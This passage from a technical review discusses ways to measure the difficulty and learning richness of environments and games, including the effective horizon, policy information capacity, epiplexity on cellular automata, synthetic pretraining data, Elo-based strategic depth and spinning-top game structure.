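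Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to environments with randomness. They modified the same games so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action, and built a version of GORP that uses neural networks. This version found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN found one, and in none where both failed.

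### Judging an environment by random policies

Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires listing every state, which is impossible for chess or Go. The calculation is difficult even for small environments. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) approximated the effective horizon by simulation in random environments with at most 122 states.

*Policy information capacity* needs no such list. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, fill neural networks with random weights, let each one act for many episodes without any training, and record the total rewards. The measure is the mutual information between the weights Θ and the reward R:

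I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when rewards vary a lot across networks. The second is small when each network gets nearly the same reward every time. A high value means that the choice of policy largely determines the reward, which should make better policies easier to find. A variant replaces R with a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent behaved optimally.

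Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on 12 standard control problems, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated figure walk. They ran 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each and compared the results with the average scores of many trained algorithms. The variant had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores, and the plain version did worse.

Neither version distinguishes solitaire Go from the combination lock. In solitaire Go, all policies that place a stone score the same, so the reward has no entropy and the capacity is zero. At the lock, which almost no policy can solve, 56,000 random networks would almost certainly all score zero, so the estimated capacity would also be zero. Low capacity is supposed to indicate a hard environment, but every policy has already mastered solitaire Go.

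Policy information capacity can also misrank the difficulty of ordinary problems. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested it on simulated robot arms that reach for a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm of the same length with one, and training confirmed this. Yet when the reward was for getting closer to the target, the measure ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest of the three arms tested.

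The variant made a different mistake. It rated the two-joint arm as easier to train when the reward depended only on whether the hand had reached the target, although the learning algorithm failed on that version without extra help. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect the random networks are the cause, because they sample a small and mostly bad region of the possible policies, while training moves a learner out of that region.

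### The same states, seen differently

The effective horizon has also had a mixed reception. Conserva and colleagues built environments in which they could change only what the agent sees, giving it either a list of numbers that fully describes the state or an image. They trained DQN on many variants of two small grid games and two Atari-style games, Freeway and Breakout, which have millions of states.

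They then tried to predict DQN's regret, which is how much less reward it earned during training than optimal play would have earned. A statistical model using the effective horizon, two older measures of difficulty, the type of game and the type of observation explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained about 60% for agents that received numbers and about 30% for agents that received images. For the agents that received images, none of the measures was a statistically significant predictor.

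This doesn't contradict the earlier correlation of 0.81, which came from a different set of environments and a different measure of success, but it does show that the correlation has limits. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledged that the effective horizon ignores generalisation, and what an agent sees affects how well it generalises. DQN did better with images than with numbers in Freeway and Breakout, but worse in the simple grid worlds. So a measure based only on an environment's states and rules leaves out part of what makes it hard for a particular learner.

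### Difficulty is not richness

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not explain why some environments produce rich learning. It would measure how much training an agent needs to reach a good policy, not how much the agent can improve along the way.

The agent that presses at random scores zero for about a billion attempts, then scores one and has nothing left to learn. It has gained only a list of 30 arbitrary presses, as useless elsewhere as the coin-flip pattern on the Go board. (Practice on many locks could teach an agent to search carefully, but practice on one lock could not.) A chess player who has spent as much effort has passed through many levels of skill and learned patterns that apply to positions they have never seen.

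Size, difficulty and richness are therefore three different properties. Solitaire Go is easy and the lock is hard, but both are poor, even though solitaire Go has an enormous number of states and the lock has very few. Chess falls far from both in size, with fewer states than solitaire Go and more than the lock, and it is richer than either. To measure richness, researchers have to look at what happens during learning. They can count levels of skill, which gives strategic depth, or estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract, which is called epiplexity.

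## Theory and tests on cellular automata: how much structure a limited learner can extract

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman at chess through self-play, without seeing any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also short. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where that knowledge came from.

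By the two standard measures of information, a trained AlphaZero network contains hardly any. Shannon entropy, H(X), measures how unpredictable X is, and applying a deterministic procedure f can't increase it: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and it obeys a similar rule: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because "run the AlphaZero program on the rules of chess" describes it almost completely. Training also uses random numbers, but a computer can generate them from a short starting number. A large file of coin flips scores far higher on both measures, although it contains nothing to learn.

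Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time. Such an observer could play perfect chess or Go with a short search program. A chess player with limited time needs knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of the pieces, which takes space to store.

### Separating structure from noise

*Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", is their measure of this kind of knowledge. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. You can first send a program that predicts the data, and then whatever the program failed to predict. If the program gave the actual data a probability of p, the second part takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. A longer program may predict better, but it costs more to send. The best program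 is the one with the smallest total:

P* = argmin over P in 𝒫_T of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

- 𝒫_T contains every program that runs within the time limit T.
- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average cost of the data once the receiver has the program.

The smallest total is the sum of two new quantities. *Epiplexity*, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program. *Time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measures how unpredictable the data remains under that program.

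For the 361 coin flips on the Go board, the best program gives both colours equal odds at every point. This program is very short, but encoding the data with it still takes 361 bits, so the pattern has a lot of entropy for its size and almost no epiplexity. A checkerboard pattern has very little entropy or epiplexity.

Pseudorandom numbers are an example of why the time limit matters. A short program generates them from a secret starting number, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. But without the secret, nobody should be able to distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, their output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

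Data has high epiplexity only if a long program shortens the description of the data by more than the program's extra length. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data exist, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their proof guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which is very slow. The evidence that text or chess games contain much more epiplexity than this comes from measurements.

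The definition also separates solitaire Go from two-player Go, which the length of the rules could not do. Suppose each position in a dataset is labeled with the score that Black can reach with best play. In solitaire Go the label is always 361, so a tiny program can predict it. In two-player Go, a program with a realistic time limit has to contain knowledge about the game to predict the label, which makes the program longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

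### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs either, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They estimate how much information a network absorbed during training rather than count the bits in its parameters, because a large network trained on little data has far more capacity than it uses.

A network trains on a stream of examples and predicts each one before learning from it. Its *loss* is the number of bits that it would need to encode the example with its current predictions. The estimate compares this loss with that of the finished network:

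|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Here Z_i is the i-th example, P_i is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of the loss during training, the sum is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each network trains on 4 million tokens, the small units into which a language model divides its data. The last column shows the final loss multiplied by another 4 million tokens.

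| Invented dataset | Average loss in each million tokens (bits per token) | Final loss | Estimated epiplexity | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 million bits | 0 |
| Pure noise | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 million bits |
| Structured data | 7, 5.5, 4.5, 4.1 | 4 | 5.1 million bits | 16 million bits |

For the structured data, the area is 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 5.1 bits per token, times a million tokens, or about 640 kilobytes. The network learns the repeating pattern almost at once and never gets better at predicting the noise, so the area is small for both. The final loss alone would not single out the structured data, because their final loss falls between the other two.

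Finzi and colleagues estimate how much structure a limited learner can extract by training networks of many sizes for different lengths of time, then choosing the one with the smallest total of model and data bits within a fixed computing budget.

The paper gives two reasons why this method is not rigorous. First, it subtracts one code length from another, and each is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible code, so the difference need not be a bound on anything. Second, even if the subtraction were sound, it would show only that some program of the estimated length exists, not that the program runs within the time limit.

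A stricter method, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher learns from the real data, and a student learns from examples that the teacher generates. Each step adds roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's examples with the student's predictions. The total is the length of an actual code for the student, with a known running time. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the method takes about 2.33 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training, while Finzi and colleagues report that it typically runs two to ten times slower. In their comparisons, the simpler estimate was usually several times larger but ranked datasets similarly. They warn that the rankings may not agree elsewhere.

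### Three rules of equal length

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on *elementary cellular automata* because these are equally simple but behave differently. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each rule's name is its eight outputs read as a binary number.

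| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New centre cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Stephen Wolfram, who studied these systems in the 1980s, sorted them into four classes by what usually happens from a random starting row:

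- Class I: all cells settle on the same value.
- Class II: the row forms simple repeating patterns. Rule 15 is an example.
- Class III: the row looks chaotic and does not settle into a repeating pattern. Rule 30 is an example.
- Class IV: complex structures form, including small patterns called gliders that travel along the row and collide. Rule 54 is an example.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They trained networks of many sizes separately on rules 15, 30 and 54, and measured the results with the stricter teacher-student method.

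Rule 15 produced little epiplexity and little entropy. In rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the row moves one place to the right and every value flips at each step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the network only has to copy the starting row 48 places to the right, wrapping around at the end. Rule 30 produced the maximum entropy and no measurable epiplexity, because the networks made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, which produced high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

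This is a clean measurement of learned structure. All three rules have eight entries, and their rows have the same 2^64 possible states, so neither the length of the rules nor the number of states could have predicted the result. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two entries.

But the result also depends on what the network has to predict. Rule 30 is a source of pure noise at 48 steps, but in another experiment a transformer learned to predict eight steps about as well as possible. Finzi and colleagues also had networks predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the answer they had already seen. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, which means the networks had more structure to learn.

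### When more computing power leaves less to learn

More computing power usually lets a network extract more structure, but Finzi and colleagues found an exception with rule 54. They trained some networks to predict the row 64 steps later directly, and others to reach it in 16 stages of four steps each, writing out the result of each stage.

With a small compute budget, networks did better predicting the answer directly than writing out the intermediate stages. The networks that predicted directly probably learned shortcuts, such as which gliders exist and what happens when they collide, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, writing out the stages suddenly became the better method, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks using it had enough compute to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a much shorter program than a catalogue of gliders.

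Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. They say the computation during self-play creates the stored knowledge that a player needs when it cannot search every line of play. This explanation is by analogy, because they did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The size of the network gives only an upper limit on how much it learned.

### From automata to puzzles and chess

Finzi and colleagues tested whether learned structure transfers by writing the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out which moves might have led to it. The second format had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two formats were about the same.

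They then trained networks from each group on 50,000 examples of a new task. The two groups did about equally well on hard chess puzzles, but the networks that had been given the position first were much more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. More structure was therefore associated with better transfer on one of the two tasks, and neither task tested transfer outside chess.

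In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to much less similar tasks. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each on a single elementary cellular automaton rule. The models received windows of 60 steps by 100 cells and predicted the row one or five steps ahead. The researchers then froze each model and trained only new input and output layers for each test, so the frozen part had to be useful without further training.

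The tests included two kinds of visual puzzle. In the easy puzzles, squares changed colour in a fixed order, while the hard ones also had shapes that moved and rotated. Most models eventually solved both kinds, so the score measured how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. In the other tests, the models had to predict moves in games between strong chess players and find the best move in Nim.

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each rule's output, which counts how many different substrings it contains. Complexity correlated with speed on the easy puzzles (0.73), speed on the hard puzzles (0.39), accuracy at chess (0.44) and speed at Nim (0.63). Models trained on classes III and IV learned the puzzles faster on average than those trained on classes I and II, and models trained on class IV did best at chess. But models trained on some chaotic rules, including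 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data lie between order and chaos.

The order of the rows mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rows in time but left each row intact, the models took far longer to learn the easy puzzles, and some never reached 80%. Complicated-looking rows were therefore not enough unless the models could also see how one row led to the next.

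The evidence for a sweet spot is weaker than the evidence for the general rise. Lempel-Ziv complexity is highest for pure noise, so it is closer to entropy than to epiplexity, and a positive correlation with it does not show that structure helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chaotic rules with weak results may be too random to predict. Randomness cannot be the whole reason when a model predicts only one step ahead, because the current row determines the next one, except for the cells at the edges of the window. In rule 150, for example, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are 1, and rule 105 does the opposite. Both rules are easy to state and apply, so it remains unclear why they made such poor training material.

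The experiment suggests that models can learn something useful from chaotic systems when they predict few enough steps ahead for the task to be feasible. It also doesn't contradict the finding that rule 30 yields only noise, since Finzi and colleagues asked their networks to predict 48 steps ahead.

### Training on automata before text

Other researchers have trained models on artificial data before ordinary language training. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the output of simple algorithms, then gave them basic tasks. Training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on retrieving one item from a long list. Training on Rule 110, another cellular automaton, helped with adding numbers whose digits were in reverse order. No single kind of data was best for every task, and shuffling the symbols in the best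 training data for each task removed the benefit.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses automata with far more variety. They run on a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the 3 by 3 block around it. Every training sequence comes from a different random network, so the model has to infer the current rule from what it has seen of the sequence so far.

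Lee and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data, then on billions of tokens of web text, mathematics or code. They compared these models with others that skipped the first stage or used different data for it. They mainly measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict, so lower values are better.

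The warm-up improved perplexity by up to 6%, and models that had it matched those without it up to 1.6 times faster, counting the warm-up itself. Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters benefited, and the largest still did after training on 98 billion tokens of text. Compared with a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, about ten times as much data, the automata still gave 5% better perplexity and 1.4 times faster learning.

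The effects on reasoning were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement on HumanEval, a programming test, was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues also tested which part of the model was responsible for the benefit. Resetting the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, did the most damage. After the warm-up, models had 22 times as many attention components that find earlier occurrences of a repeated pattern as untrained models. This supports their view that the models learned a general skill of finding and continuing patterns from the automata.

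The best level of complexity for the automata depended on the target data. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far gzip could compress each sequence. Models for web text and mathematics gained most from sequences that shrank to no less than half their original size, while models for code did best with simpler sequences, which shrank to between 30% and 40%. The real data showed the same pattern, with code shrinking to 32% of its size and web text and mathematics to between 60% and 70%. They suggest matching the complexity of artificial data to that of the target, which is practical, but they tested too few datasets to establish it as a rule.

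### Why a high score does not guarantee transfer

The difference between code and mathematics makes it hard to rank data on a single scale of usefulness. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model takes in, not what the structure is about. The training-curve estimate also doesn't separate general patterns from isolated facts. A network trained repeatedly on the same list of coin flips can lower its loss by memorising the list, and that drop adds to the area under the curve.

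*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) constructs a case in which models trained on the dataset with the higher estimate of total learned structure do worse on an unfamiliar task than models trained on the other dataset. The result comes from one fixed training set-up, and a higher estimate can still go with better performance in other cases.

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images using the same computing budget. They found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the images, where more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. They think this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. They also re-examined an earlier method that favours whichever parts of a text collection a model is learning fastest. The method had improved results on other tasks, and they found that it also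 raised epiplexity.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose data during training. The final loss isn't available yet, so it uses the current loss instead. This makes the method similar to learnability, a rule for selecting environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current learner. The compute required is still an obstacle, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the usual ways to estimate epiplexity gives a low-compute signal for each batch of training data.

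### Predicting is not acting

All of these learners predict data that someone else chose, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent affects what it sees. If an agent presses buttons at random on the lock that gives no sign of a mistake until after all 30 presses, it fails about a billion times for each success. Predicting "it stays shut" is then almost always right, so there is almost nothing to learn from a record of these attempts. A learner could get the code immediately from a record made by someone who knows it. An environment's epiplexity therefore depends on whose experience we measure.

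An environment can also have structure for a predictor to learn without giving an agent any room to improve. Rule 54 has no actions or rewards, so no policy can do better than another, however much a network can learn about its gliders.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a version of epiplexity for agents, defined as the mutual information between the agent's internal state after learning and a variable Z that describes its particular environment. A test's designer has to supply Z, and where nobody can, the proposal falls back on the compression-based definition. The agent version counts everything the agent knows about Z, whether or not it is useful elsewhere. For the secret coin-flip pattern on the Go board, Z would be the pattern, and an agent that had memorised it would score 361 bits.

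## Measurements of existing games: levels of skill and cycles between strategies

Board games are a convenient place to measure room for improvement, because players of many strengths already exist and someone usually records who beat whom. Most of these measurements use the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers predicts how well the first will score against the second:

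expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, rising to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the predictions.

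### Counting levels of skill

Cauwet and colleagues define the *strategic depth* of a game, for a given set of players, as the length of the longest chain in which each player beats the next at least 60% of the time. A game of pure chance has a depth of 1, because no player can expect to beat another more than half the time.

Under the Elo formula, a player needs a lead of 400 · log₁₀(0.6/0.4) = 70.4 points to score 60%. If the ratings are accurate and the set includes players at every level, the number of steps in the chain is the rating gap between the best and worst players divided by 70.4. Cauwet and colleagues call this gap the *playing-level complexity*.

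An older version of the idea uses bigger steps. In *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan (2014) recalls figures from a discussion of László Mérő's 1990 book *Ways of Thinking*, which counted the steps from a typical adult beginner to the world champion, with the stronger player scoring 75% at each step. Chess had 11 steps of 200 points each, from about 600 to 2,800.

| Game | Depth in 60% steps, Cauwet and colleagues | Depth in 75% steps, Mérő as Regan recalls it |
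|---|---|---|
| Go, 19 by 19 | 40 | 25 |
| Chess | 16 | 11 |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 14 | – |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 11 | 14 |
| Checkers | 8 | 10 |
| Backgammon | 4 | 10 |
| Poker | 1 | – |

Both columns put Go far ahead of chess, but both are only rough rankings. The 60% column does not follow its own formula. For 9 by 9 Go, Cauwet and colleagues found a gap of about 2,200 points between a program that moves at random and the best program on a server where programs play each other. Dividing by 70.4 points per step gives a depth of about 31, but the column lists 14. A depth of 14 would need steps of 157 points, which corresponds to a 71% score. Mérő's range for chess is also 2,200 points, so the formula would again give about 31, but the column lists 16.

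The figure for full-sized Go was calculated differently. A contributor to a French Go mailing list found 13 levels among European players using 75% steps. Cauwet and colleagues multiplied this by 2.7 to convert to 60% steps, which gave 35, but they judged 40 more likely because the 13 levels had to coincide with whole Go ranks.

The columns also rank the games differently. Shogi is deeper than chess in one column and shallower in the other. Backgammon has almost the same depth as chess in one column and a quarter of its depth in the other.

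### How luck and the choice of players change the count

Backgammon and poker show a problem with the definition. Dice and cards let weaker players win more often, so a single game or hand separates players less clearly. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates this with two variants of chess. In deca-chess, the players play ten games, and whoever wins more games wins the match. In coin-chess, they first toss a three-sided coin, and depending on the result, one player wins, the other wins, or they play a normal game.

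Deca-chess, coin-chess and ordinary chess require exactly the same knowledge of chess, but they differ in depth. We can calculate each game's depth from the 2,200-point range if we assume that no chess game is drawn and that a tied match counts as half a win. At deca-chess, a 29-point lead is enough to score 60%, so the range contains about 77 steps. Coin-chess requires a 241-point lead, which gives about 9 steps. Ordinary chess has 31.

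Regan mentions both problems but considers them irrelevant for most board games, where everyone agrees on what counts as one game. That is reasonable for comparing Go with chess, but the low figure for poker is nearly meaningless. Poker players normally play hundreds of hands in a session, and the measured depth would rise if a session counted as one game.

The choice of players can matter just as much. Killall-Go uses the moves of Go, but Black starts with several extra stones and White wins by keeping even one stone alive. Cauwet and colleagues compared it with ordinary Go on a 9 by 9 board, using versions of one program that differed only in how many trial games they simulated before each move. With the five weakest versions, the playing-level complexity was 275 points for Killall-Go with four extra stones and 253 for Go. With all 15 versions, it was 1,382 for Killall-Go and 349 for Go.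 More than 400 of Killall-Go's additional points came from a single pair, because the version with 550 simulations beat the one with 500 by a wide margin. This makes it hard to conclude that Killall-Go is four times as deep as Go.

Their experiments also suggest that the Elo formula is inaccurate for large differences in skill. If it were exact, the gaps between neighbouring players would add up to the gap measured by comparing the strongest player directly with the weakest, but the two differed. This error also affects any depth calculated from a range of ratings.

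A game's depth can also include levels that nobody can climb. Cauwet and colleagues give the example of a game that the older player wins. It has one level for each different birth date, but practice is useless. The number of levels measures room for improvement only if players can move up a level by learning.

### The strategy ladder

Frank Lantz and colleagues considered this climb in *Depth in Strategic Games* (2017) and proposed the *strategy ladder*. Browne describes the ladder with three imaginary games in *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2018). The first has a simple winning strategy, and once players learn it they have nothing left to do. The second has only strategies that are too hard for a beginner to find. The third, which is the interesting one, has some strategies that a beginner can see immediately and others of steadily increasing complexity that players discover as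 they gain experience.

The ladder distinguishes games with the same number of rungs by how hard each rung is to reach. Solitaire Go and the combination lock that gives no sign of a mistake each have only one rung, so neither offers a sequence of improvements. The rung in solitaire Go is trivial to reach, but a learner reaches the lock's only by luck.

Browne (2022), in *Measuring Games*, tries to detect such a ladder without human players. A standard search program plays against a copy of itself that is allowed twice as many simulated games per move. Both budgets then double, and the two play again. As long as the side with the larger budget keeps winning, deeper search still helps. In simple games, that side's win rate soon falls to 50%. In Browne's chart of about 30 games, 19 by 19 Go is at one end, and tic-tac-toe and the Māori game Mū Tōrere are at the other. A game decided by a die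 roll correctly gives no signal.

A run can take as little as 20 seconds, so this method works for a new game, whereas counting levels among humans requires years of results. Browne notes, however, that the outcome depends on how long the program runs, and that the curves show only that strategies could exist.

An even simpler version uses just two players. *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (Liu, Togelius and colleagues, 2017) searched 14,400 variants of a space-battle game for those in which a planning program most reliably beat one that just spins and shoots. This measure reaches its maximum once the planner wins every game, so it cannot show whether there are levels of skill above the planner's.

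*Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, by Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, argues that whether one game is deeper than another depends on who is playing, whereas Lantz and colleagues treat depth as an objective property of a game. One person may be good at long-term planning, another at calculating probabilities and a third at keeping a straight face. The Killall-Go results support the view that depth depends on the players, since adding a few more versions of the same program changed the comparison completely.

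### Cycles and the spinning top

A rating gives each player a single number, so it can't describe a *cyclic* relation, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one player always chose rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three would end up with the same rating, although each would win every game against one of the others. A relation is *transitive* if stronger players beat all weaker ones.

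Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy combine levels of skill with cycles between strategies. Players want to improve and start beating people who used to beat them, which requires a transitive component. They also want a variety of styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others, which produces cycles. Styles should matter less as players approach perfection, so there should be few cycles among the strongest strategies. There should also be few cycles among the weakest, because very few strategies lose to everything. A graph with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as its width would then look like a spinning top. The paper calls games with this shape *Games of Skill*.

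A strategy here is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation. To sort strategies into levels, they use the *Nash equilibrium*, which in a symmetric zero-sum game is a mixture of strategies that nothing can beat on average. If f(i, j) is the result when strategy i plays strategy j, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the mixture plays each strategy i with a probability pᵢ such that

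Σ pᵢ · f(i, j) ≥ 0 for every strategy j

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays each option a third of the time. *Nash clustering* repeats this calculation:

1. Find the equilibrium of the whole set of strategies. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
2. Put every strategy that it uses into the top cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and start again with the rest.

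Suppose a game has a champion strategy that beats everything, a hopeless one that loses to everything, and rock, paper and scissors in between. The first equilibrium always plays the champion, so the champion forms the first cluster by itself. Rock, paper and scissors then form the second cluster, and the hopeless strategy forms the last. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, a small example of the spinning-top shape, which is widest in the middle.

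Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a cluster does not lose on average to any lower cluster if both sides mix their strategies optimally. A single strategy may still lose to one from a lower cluster.

### The nine-game study

Tic-tac-toe has around 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so Czarnecki and colleagues had to work with samples. They chose eight small games: Go and Quoridor, each on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, 3 by 3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a reversed tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. For each game, they created 2,000 players using standard search programs. Some looked up to nine moves ahead and moved at random if the game went on longer. Others did the same while trying to lose. Another group estimated the value of moves from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games. The researchers made 50 versions of each setting, using different random numbers.

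Every pair played two games, with each player starting once. Removing players with identical results left about 1,000 per game on average. For the ninth game, the video game StarCraft II, the researchers used existing results from about 900 versions of DeepMind's program AlphaStar.

All nine games showed the shape, with the largest clusters near the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues drew a skewed bell curve through the cluster sizes but set no threshold for how well the curve had to fit, so this conclusion depends on how the plots look.

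The choice of players also affected the shape. The eight small games have a narrow lower end partly because the researchers deliberately added players that try to lose. AlphaStar's results also have this lower end, although no version of AlphaStar tries to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the earliest versions behave like deliberate losers because later versions were trained to beat them, while the earliest versions never learned to defend themselves. They say that the plot therefore reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II, and that an even sample of weak players should produce only the upper half of the spinning top.

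For tic-tac-toe, they also calculated, without sampling, a guaranteed minimum length for the longest cycle among players who look a given number of moves ahead. This minimum fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. The result is better evidence that cycles become rarer with skill, though it comes from a very shallow game.

### Games that fail, and disagreements about the ones that pass

Several games that theorists invented for study lack the shape of a Game of Skill. Rock-paper-scissors is a single cluster, with no stronger or weaker strategies. In Blotto, two players secretly divide the same number of soldiers among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Its clusters keep growing towards the top because a player who favours any battlefield is predictable, so good play requires mixing more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker looks similar to Blotto and also fails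 the test, but self-play on it made a small language model better at maths. A game can therefore lead to transfer for some learners without being a Game of Skill.

Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) took a more cautious view in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, using related data. They drew each game as a network, with an arrow from each strategy to those that beat it. Seven versions of AlphaGo formed a simple order with no cycles. A sample of players for 3 by 3 Go, built the same way as in the nine-game study, formed strong cycles. They attribute the difference to the players, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, while the sample was meant to cover many ways of playing. The board sizes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the players.

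Omidshafiei and colleagues then placed games on a map according to the features of their networks. Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four were close together. The AlphaStar results were in another part of the map, next to artificial games made from random numbers, even though Czarnecki and colleagues had classed them all as Games of Skill. So two methods from the same laboratory sort the games slightly differently. Omidshafiei and colleagues found their results fairly stable when they varied the sample of players, but warn that such results always depend on which players are included. They also say that they do not try to answer what makes a game interesting.

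### Players who recognise each other

The dependence on players is most extreme when the set includes every possible strategy. Cauwet and colleagues show this with an imaginary group of Go players, each with a number. At the start of a game, Black encodes her number in stones at the top of the board, and White encodes his at the bottom. Whoever has the higher number resigns, so player 1 beats player 2, who beats player 3, and so on. If the stones can encode b bits, the chain has 2^b players, none of whom needs to know anything about Go beyond how to place stones and resign.

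Czarnecki and colleagues use the same trick to prove that long cycles exist. Their players also announce their numbers, but then look up the result in a shared table and play to produce it. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses. If each player beats everyone ranked below them, except that the bottom player beats the top one, the table contains a cycle that includes every player.

The length of the cycle depends on how much the players can communicate while either of them can still win. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible. For any pattern of results, such a game has a set of 2^n strategies (rounded down to a whole number) that produces it. Rock-paper-scissors has n = 0, because the first move ends the game. For tic-tac-toe, a computer search gave n = 5.58, so any pattern of results is possible among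 47 strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues divide the Go board into two halves of 180 points, one for each player, and leave the centre empty. Each player can fill their half in 180! different orders, so their choice of order can send more than 1,000 bits. The player who is supposed to lose can still resign afterwards. Go therefore contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. In ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft II, which accepts 60 actions a second, players could send at least 36,000 bits through tiny movements.

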